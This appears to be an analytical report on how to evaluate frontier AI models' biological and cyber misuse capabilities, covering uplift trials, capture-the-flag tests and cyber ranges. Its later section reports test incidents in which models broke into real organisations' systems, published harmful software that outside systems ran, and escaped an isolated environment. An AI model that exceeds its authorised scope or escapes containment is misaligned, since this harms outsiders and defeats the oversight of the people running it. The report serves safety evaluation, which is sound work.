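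The guidance covers the general models, and the appendix's table lists design among the capabilities to measure, but the appendix's advice is mostly about laboratory assistance. OpenAI's experiment suggests that developers could partly fill this gap by setting a harmless design task, using a specialised tool as the baseline, and having a laboratory measure the result. Experts would still have to judge how far success on that task indicates ability on more dangerous ones.

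Evaluators should also test whether a general model can operate specialised tools for someone who does not know how to use them, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends. SecureBio tests a related skill with ReproBAIT, in which an AI agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards achieved between 78% and 107%, depending on the task, according to SecureBio. If a general model can rebuild a specialised one, an assessment that excludes specialised models will miss part of what the general model can do.

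## How is the help a model gives to people measured, and what have such studies found?

An uplift study measures what people achieve with a model's help, whereas the biological tests described so far grade what the model itself produces. Researchers give one group the model and the internet, give a similar group only the internet, without AI, and compare the results. The difference between the groups is the most direct evidence of what the model adds on that task. Anthropic compares its models with the internet because that is the alternative people can most easily use.

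*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word suggests that a model's help always works. A model that gives confident but wrong advice could leave people worse off than a search engine would.

### Three kinds of study

In appendix D, NIST describes three kinds of uplift study:

- **Task studies** have people do computational or web-based work.
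- **End-to-end planning studies** cover everything from the first idea to the release of an agent, but only on paper.
- **Laboratory studies** have people do practical work at the bench.

NIST considers laboratory studies the most comprehensive and demanding. Planning studies cover more of the route to harm, but a plan can score highly even if its author could never carry it out.

### Making the comparison fair

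Researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model. If people chose their own group, keen users of AI might all choose the one with the model, and their skill would look like the model's effect. When groups are small, chance can still put several able people in the same one. NIST recommends testing participants' skills on arrival instead of relying on their own accounts, and the tests would reveal such an imbalance.

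Participants should have about as much expertise as the actor in the threat profile, and time to get used to the model beforehand. Researchers also have to stop the groups from sharing information. If someone with the model passes its advice to someone in the control group, that group does better and the measured effect shrinks.

A study's time limits should also match the actor's. If a study gives participants a few hours for what would take the actor several weeks, NIST suggests making the task proportionally smaller. Laboratory studies should allow repeated attempts, because people typically improve a lot after their first failures. With only one attempt, a study would mostly measure beginners' mistakes and miss any help the model gives in correcting them.

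NIST recommends recording whether people finish, along with other measures such as how fast they work and how confident they feel. It also suggests paying close attention to unusually strong performers. Suppose ten people without a model all score 20 out of 100. With the model, nine still score 20 and one scores 90. The average rises only to 27, but one person has come close to a full solution, and one capable attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. The high score might also reflect luck or earlier training, which is another reason to test participants' skills before the study begins.

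### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a task without AI, and that a developer would worry if a model raised this to 15%. Researchers usually call a difference *significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. They also want a good chance, usually 80%, of getting a significant result when the effect is real. This chance is the study's *power*. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

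(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² = 137

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part reflects how much the results vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the effect. A slightly different version of the formula gives 140, so the study needs roughly 280 people in all. Smaller effects need far more:

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
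|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | about 50 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

Suppose the model does triple the success rate, from 5% to 15%, but the study has only ten people per group. Even if nobody in the control group succeeds, at least five of the ten people with the model would have to succeed for the difference to be significant on the usual exact test. The chance of that is about 1%, so the study would almost certainly report no significant effect.

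NIST therefore advises using samples large enough "to rule out concerning effect sizes" and reporting clear error bounds. If the range of plausible effects still includes a worrying one, the study has not ruled it out, regardless of the result of its significance test. Scores on a scale usually carry more information than pass-or-fail results, so a small study that uses them can detect a large difference in the quality of people's plans.

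Several early trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two Anthropic trials. The first, in 2024, divided 30 experts among three groups and found no significant uplift. The second, a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people, found no evidence of uplift. Trials of that size could easily have missed a moderate effect.

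### Planning studies since 2024

The guidance cites two planning studies, both from 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, the research organisation RAND had teams plan an attack, some with a language model and some without, and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans.

The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. They used either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies tested models from 2023 and could have missed modest effects even from those models.

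Anthropic reported a clearer effect in its May 2025 safety report for the Claude Opus 4 model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Participants who had access to a model used versions without safeguards.

| What participants had | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
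| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The company considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but the company judged it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. This caution was justified, because the ratio would have been about 2.9 if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%.

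No model could have reached the upper limit of 5 in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans in the other group would have given a ratio of only 4. The company had a second criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but the example shows why researchers should report the scores as well as the ratio. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so none would have worked as written.

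By April 2026, Anthropic was running planning trials with PhD-level biologists instead of novices. In a trial for its Claude Mythos Preview model, the biologists had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Model used | People | Average critical failures out of 18 |
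|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. But its best protocol still had two critical failures, so the group missed the company's threshold for a notable result, an average below 1.8. Whether this counts as uplift depends on the outcome chosen, because the protocols were better with the model but neither group produced a complete one.

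The table also shows how noisy such small trials are. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5 but did worse. The earlier group had four days to complete its 16 hours, while the later groups had three. With ten people per group, chance could also explain much of the gap.

In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. They also saw the model elaborate on participants' unworkable ideas instead of challenging them.

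Trials with specialists matter even if well-resourced groups gain relatively little from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that a modest gain could have greater consequences in their hands. A trial with novices cannot show how much a model would help a state laboratory. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more recent trial in which 20 novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used a pre-release version of a model called Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model. Nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi group scored zero. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion.

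The zeros are somewhat reassuring about typical novices, and the comparison is relevant to Beam's marginal risk if attackers can already use Kimi K3. But nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it could not measure how much more AI helps than the internet alone. Because only one of ten people scored above zero, the true share among similar novices could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The report also cites a "significant outlier" as a reason for caution about the averages. Under NIST's advice, that person's work would deserve the closest examination.

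*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a larger planning trial, which randomised 527 red teams into three groups and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Experts graded the work without knowing which group it came from. Overall uplift was below the threshold the researchers had set, although uplift on radiological tasks was slightly above it. Biological tasks were of least concern. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 175 teams, enough to detect fairly modest effects. But the value of a below-threshold result depends on how well the threshold was chosen, and the trial still tested only work on paper.

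### Novices in a laboratory

The most informative study so far is a trial that Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. It was much larger than an earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone but was too small to give significant results. In the Active Site trial, described by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence.

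The study's design followed much of NIST's advice. Participants all had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups, and all began with a basic laboratory skill. They could attempt each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The two groups worked in separate rooms without email or messaging, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

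The control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the summaries that search engines show above their results. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August.

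| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | p = 0.759; ratio between 0.24 and 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | p = 0.025 |

The first row is the main result, which the researchers had named in advance. AI did not significantly raise the number of people who completed the core tasks. But the ratio could plausibly be as high as 2.62, which would mean a success rate of about 17% instead of 6.6%. The trial therefore did not rule out an increase of more than ten percentage points, about as large as the one in the sample-size example.

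Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12%. Running a pilot to get a realistic baseline can therefore matter as much as recruiting more people.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The cell-growing result also needs some caution because the researchers tested only for improvement, and testing for a difference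 in either direction would give higher p-values.

Judging by the trial, mid-2025 models probably helped novices only a little. The trial did not test other things an attacker would have to do, such as find a laboratory, buy materials and join all the steps together.

The result surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Risk estimates that rest on expert opinion alone may therefore be unreliable.

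### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly. Some evidence from the trial fits this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because its videos show people what to do with their hands.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they went back to the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. One of the core tasks began with a step that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI passed this step but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

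Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those 29 is 41%. The models had often given wrong advice on a purely computational problem, so part of the failure was not due to poor manual skill.

The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because those who chose correctly may also have been more able in other ways. Still, it changes what the trial implies about later models, because developers can fix a model's wrong answers about DNA, whereas better text would not make up for a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

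Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the control group learned to grow cells without AI. But very few people completed all three core tasks, so practical difficulty remained a barrier over eight weeks.

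### Does success at a computer predict success in a laboratory?

A computer-based study from the same period had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on eight sets of biology problems, with or without AI, for up to 13 hours on the longest set. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

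Broadly the same models multiplied accuracy by about four in a study done on computers and success by perhaps 1.4 in one done in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* rightly warns against comparing such figures directly. One study measured correct answers and the other completed physical tasks. Ratios also depend on the baseline. When 55% of people can already grow cells without AI, no model can multiply success by more than about 1.8.

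In the computer study, ten people did most of the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with AI and without it, and a few participants found some of the questions online. These problems are unlikely to account for all of such a large effect, but they make its exact size less certain than the figure of 4.16 suggests.

Uplift measured on a computer still differs too much from uplift measured in the laboratory to serve as an estimate of it. As with the troubleshooting benchmarks, a novice at the bench needs more than a right answer on a screen. People often failed to get the best from the models even in computer-based tasks, where Zhang and colleagues found that models alone frequently outperformed novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, and heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells.

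Computer-based studies might still predict which of two models would be more useful in a laboratory. Checking this would require testing several generations of models both on computers and in the laboratory, because two studies of roughly the same models are not enough. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a proposal for this by a co-author of the laboratory trial. The co-author proposes running randomised trials perhaps twice a year and using the results to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model in between. NIST similarly suggests that developers use yearly laboratory studies to find the critical capabilities and then write benchmarks for them. A test of choosing DNA pieces would be an obvious first benchmark.

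Until then, a developer can reasonably treat strong uplift in computer-based trials as a reason for caution and further testing. Anthropic did roughly this with Opus 4. The company called text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real situations, but applied a similar threshold to them to be conservative.

### How far models have moved on

Results from laboratory trials go out of date quickly. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on a virology test, compared with 48% for Opus 4.6 and an average of 22% for experts. In September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological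 weapon. The company thought the model still could not replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon.

The 2025 laboratory result is therefore poor evidence that late-2026 models are safe. Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the original result and asked them to predict the result of a repeat trial. The median forecast for the group with AI was a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look low, because Rodriguez and colleagues later found that some of the mistakes that held participants back have already gone. But better advice may help less than expected if hands-on work becomes the main obstacle, and only another trial can show how much it helps.

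A large effect in such a trial would not mean an equally large increase in risk. The same forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They expected the risk to roughly double rather than increase fivefold, because an attacker would still need a motive, materials and a way past other defences.

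## How should cyber capabilities be measured?

A cyberattack needs no laboratory or controlled materials, and most of the work happens on computers. Evaluators can therefore have a model attempt something very close to the real task on a practice system. Appendix E of the guidance, on cyber misuse, relies on this kind of testing much more than appendix D can for biology.

The developer still starts from a threat profile. NIST suggests asking whether the attacker would direct the model step by step or leave it to work alone, how reliable the model would have to be, and which defences it would face. The developer also has to be specific about the capability, because a common website flaw and an operating system flaw are both "vulnerabilities" but differ greatly in how hard they are to find and how much damage they allow.

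### Practice systems

NIST calls this approach *direct measurement*. The model works with real or realistic computer systems, in surroundings where it should be unable to harm anyone. Appendix E describes three main kinds of test:

| Test | What the model has to do | How evaluators score it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in code | Identify weaknesses in real open-source software, or in code to which evaluators have added some | Compare its findings with a list of known flaws |
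| Capture-the-flag | Get into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text | Check whether it submits the right text within a set number of messages |
| Cyber range | Work through a simulated network of machines | Check whether it can carry out particular stages of an attack |

Comparing a model's findings with a list of known flaws can give misleading results. Suppose evaluators add 20 flaws to a program, and a model reports 50 flaws, 15 of which are on the list. It has found 75% of the added flaws, but 70% of its reports look wrong. Wrong reports would hardly hinder an attacker who can check them automatically, but they might make one who has to check each by hand give up. Some of the other 35 reports could also be genuine flaws that nobody knew about, especially in real software, so a model can lose marks for finding something new.

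A capture-the-flag result is easier to score, because evaluators only need to check whether the model found the hidden text, or flag. NIST notes in a footnote that the term can refer to just this scoring method. Some of these tests reuse puzzles from hacking competitions, but evaluators can also write realistic tasks and hide a flag in them.

Automatic scoring works less well for social engineering (tricking people into giving access), because the test needs people to trick. An expert can also try a real cyber task with the model's help. NIST considers this valuable evidence, but there is no standard way to separate the expert's contribution from the model's. NIST recommends such exercises more for exploring a risk than for comparing models.

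### Why a puzzle score is only a comparison

Competition puzzles are popular benchmarks because each comes with its own self-contained system. But they are smaller and simpler than real software, and they are designed to be solvable and fun. Someone looking for a flaw in a real product does not know whether one exists. A model that solves 70% of the puzzles would therefore not necessarily be able to break into 70% of real products.

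NIST therefore uses puzzle scores to compare a model with other models or with people. If a new model does worse than publicly available models, it is probably not much better than they are at finding real flaws. If it fails puzzles that experts solve quickly, it will probably also fail real tasks that take experts much longer. NIST calls each comparison only "some evidence" and advises developers to ask several independent experts whether the puzzles relate to the real tasks as the developers assume.

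The comparison with people assumes that tasks which take experts longer are also harder for models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar assumption when it estimates models' *time horizons*, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human experts would need. AISI calls such benchmarks inexact because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete some that people find hard. Digital Today reported that in one of AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to complete a task that might take an expert about 12 hours.

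Results from Irregular, a company that builds cyber tests, raise the same doubt. Its FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware, with challenges at four levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Chance may explain part of this, but the difficulty labels do not seem to match how hard the tasks are for the models. A model that fails an "easy" task may still solve a "hard" one, so failure on quick puzzles is less reassuring than appendix E suggests.

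Leading models also solve more capture-the-flag tasks than they used to. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 71.4% of AISI's most difficult tasks, and Anthropic's Mythos solved 68.6%, according to Digital Today.

### Choosing the tasks and the agent

NIST recommends that a set of tests have both breadth and depth. Breadth means covering the variety of real tasks that matter for the threat profile. A model that is good at finding memory errors in programs may be poor at finding design flaws in a login system, so a test of one skill is weak evidence about the other.

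Depth means that the tasks range from easy to very hard and leave *headroom*, room for a better model to score higher. Evaluators can create several levels of difficulty from a single task by changing how much they tell the model about the flaw it must exploit. Recording how long experts take helps rank the tasks, although Irregular's results suggest checking that ranking against how models perform.

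How well a cyber test elicits a model's capabilities depends heavily on the agent set-up, meaning the scaffolding and tools around the model. NIST recommends using a separate *development set* of similar tasks to choose the set-up, and reading the records of failed runs to find out what went wrong.

NIST suggests giving the model roughly the tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger, a file editor and perhaps a web browser. Suppose a model fails 12 of 20 development tasks, and in five of those failures it tried to use a program that wasn't installed. The evaluators can install the program and tell the model it is available before starting the real test.

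A poor set-up can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap agent set-up then closed the gap between Mythos and other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The company sells cyber services and calls for more investment in them, so it has an interest in alarming results. But this finding is easier to believe because it undermines the company's own ranking.

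If a developer uses another model as a proxy and its own model scores well below it with a basic set-up, the difference might disappear once users build a better set-up. NIST advises developers to estimate how much performance could improve in this way after release, and to allow for more improvement if existing set-ups suit the new model badly. It offers no method for making the estimate and says better methods are needed. Until better methods exist, a sensible starting point would be how much users improved the developer's previous model.

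### Attempts and cost

Longer reasoning and repeated attempts can raise a model's score but also cost more. NIST recommends recording or controlling the cost of a test, to match what an attacker might spend or to make comparisons fair.

Here is an invented example with two models. Model A succeeds in 30% of its attempts, which cost $100 each. Model B succeeds in only 8%, but its attempts cost $10 each. The table gives the chance of at least one success:

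| What the attacker can afford | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with either model | 30% | 8% |
| $100 | 30% | 57% |
| $300 | 66% | 92% |

For model B with $100, which pays for ten attempts, the calculation is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

Model A looks nearly four times as capable as model B when judged on single attempts, but someone with $100 to spend is almost twice as likely to succeed with model B.

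The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success and keep trying. NIST notes that some attacks, such as those against closely watched systems, need high accuracy on every attempt.

Readers also need to know which measure an evaluator is reporting. Irregular states that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges (91%) at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on a set of longer scenarios. The two percentages are not comparable.

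Repeating every task many times is expensive, so it makes sense to repeat some more than others. AISI's open-source tool, optstop, keeps running a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimates are stable.

### Published solutions

Contamination is a particular problem in cyber testing because competitors in security contests publish their solutions, and security databases describe known flaws. Letting the model browse the web as an expert would can therefore make a test more realistic but less trustworthy, since the model may find the answers online.

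NIST recommends using private test data and respecting *canary strings*, unusual pieces of text that test authors put in their files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. Evaluators can also use flaws that are too recent for the model to have seen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

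The model may have memorized the other 61%, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI used the rebuilt version because the original no longer distinguished between models. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by testing an older model, trained before either set of flaws was published. If its score fell just as sharply on the newer set, that set is probably harder. A test built from recent flaws also goes out of date quickly, since the next model may have been trained on text describing them.

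### A network with no planted way in

NIST noted in its second draft, published in January 2025, that there were few purpose-built tests that simulated whole networks. AISI has since built several, called ranges, which it describes as simulated networks that experts construct around a sequence of steps, starting when an attacker first has access to the network. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company.

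In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Evaluators can also use the average number of steps to compare models that never finished.

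AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Nobody deliberately left a way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a route by itself.

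AISI's test avoids one of the main objections to puzzles, which is that somebody has made sure there is a solution. The models received only a goal, to gain administrative control of a company's research systems. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards so that the test measured capability alone.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
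| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) is the source for the times and costs. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Some headlines gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as five hours, presumably from its fastest run. The median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

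The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. The result comes close to OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability, which a model can meet by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

The $168 cost matters for appendix E's advice on budgets because few criminal groups would find it an obstacle. A threat profile can hardly assume that the price of running the model would deter attackers. A strict spending limit would also have hidden the result. AISI's February 2026 estimate that models' cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months used a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-6.2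 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many, so under the earlier limit a typical run would have ended long before the model succeeded.

### What the range left out

AISI listed many limitations, which Zorz summarizes. They do not all point in the same direction:

| Feature of the test | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| No people or AI systems responded to alarms | Made the attack easier |
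| One built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons | Made the attack easier |
| The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Made the attack easier |
| A set-up error gave the models a better starting position | Made the attack easier |
| No human helped, and a better agent set-up or bigger budget was possible | Understated what attackers could do |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Could go either way |

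The set-up error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones, so the test is much better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of whether they could get in from outside. The comparison between models is more reliable. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed every time, the newer models are more capable.

The missing defenders are probably the bigger limitation. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody investigated alarms or shut the intruder out. Suppose that each attempt at some step has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack. If neither happens, the model tries again. Its chance of eventually succeeding is:

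0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.33

If nobody were monitoring the network, the same model would eventually succeed almost every time. The numbers are invented, but they show why a 100% success rate on an unmonitored network could fall sharply on a well-run one. NIST tells developers to consider the defences a model would meet and how attackers and defenders would adapt, and testing on a cyber range with active defenders would be the obvious way to do that.

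AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A skilled person might steer a model away from dead ends or take over when it got stuck. Zero Energy tests only the threat profile in which the model works alone.

### How much headroom is left?

AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Instead, the success rate went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. A developer that had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol could not have told from the success rate that models would solve it so soon.

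The best models now succeed on every run of the range, so their success rates no longer separate them. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with any true success rate above about 74%, but more runs would narrow that interval only a little. Evaluators can still learn from the range for a while if they record time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time that GPT-6 Astra did, and about 40% of the money.

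Partial scores would give earlier warning. The Last Ones has 32 steps, so evaluators could see progress before any model finished. Steps are harder to count on a network with no planned route, because two models might take completely different routes. Evaluators could still record broad stages, such as gaining control of a first machine or reaching the research systems.

Another answer is to have the next test ready before models solve the present one. FrontierCyber still has some headroom, since neither OpenAI model in Irregular's comparison solved an elite challenge. But Zero Energy shows that a score of zero offers little reassurance. Building the tests is also likely to be harder than running them. At the median price, all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have cost about $2,000, whereas the network needed specialist designers and a government security review.

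### When a test reaches real systems

Appendix E recommends direct measurement in "isolated, simulated, or otherwise non-harmful contexts". In 2026, several tests turned out not to be isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, which dated from January.

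All four happened in tests that Irregular had built. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. When models came across real systems, they attacked them in search of the flag. In the most serious case identified in July, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another case, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran.

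Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the test set-up, because the models wrote in their reasoning that they believed everything was simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved badly by pursuing the task recklessly and interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

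Incidents of this kind are hard to find afterwards. The July review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access. If staff had read 1,000 of those runs at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The review also missed a set of runs that had internet access, including the one behind the fourth incident. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The two affected organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed anything, so evaluators cannot rely on victims to report incidents.

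Anthropic says that checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also thinks clearer instructions might have helped, but the evidence for that is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers replayed its run with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time, which is still far too often to rely on instructions alone.

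Cutting off internet access is not a complete solution either. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In a separate case, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In October, AISI described changes it had made to its test security and the work still to do.

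These incidents expose a gap in the guidance. In biology, NIST warns at length that a realistic test could itself cause harm. Its advice on running cyber evaluations covers the choice of tasks, elicitation, cost, contamination and documentation, but not how to check that the test system is sealed off. NIST even lists a web browser among the tools that may improve a model's performance. The gap was easier to overlook in January 2025, when models could do much less damage if they escaped the test system.

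A final version of appendix E should treat containment as part of the measurement. Evaluators would test the network's isolation before each series of runs, state which systems the model may attack, watch the runs live and be able to stop them. They would also need a good reason to allow internet access, since in most cyber tests it adds risks of contamination and of harm to outsiders. These precautions would make tests slower and perhaps less realistic, but evaluators have less reason to assume that a practice attack will stay on the practice network as models become more capable.

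## How far can the results be trusted?

Even a carefully run and properly contained test gives only uncertain evidence about misuse risk. NIST calls its methods "still nascent" and warns that developers who follow every practice cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse their model.

### Why a result may mislead

Good or bad performance on one task may not carry over to another, even if the two look related. In the uplift studies, AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks but only modestly more successful in a laboratory.

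Attackers may also have more time and expertise than evaluators, and users keep experimenting with ways to improve the model after release. NIST says evaluators working to a deadline cannot realistically recreate all of this experimentation. The improvements are hard to reverse because methods that work tend to spread.

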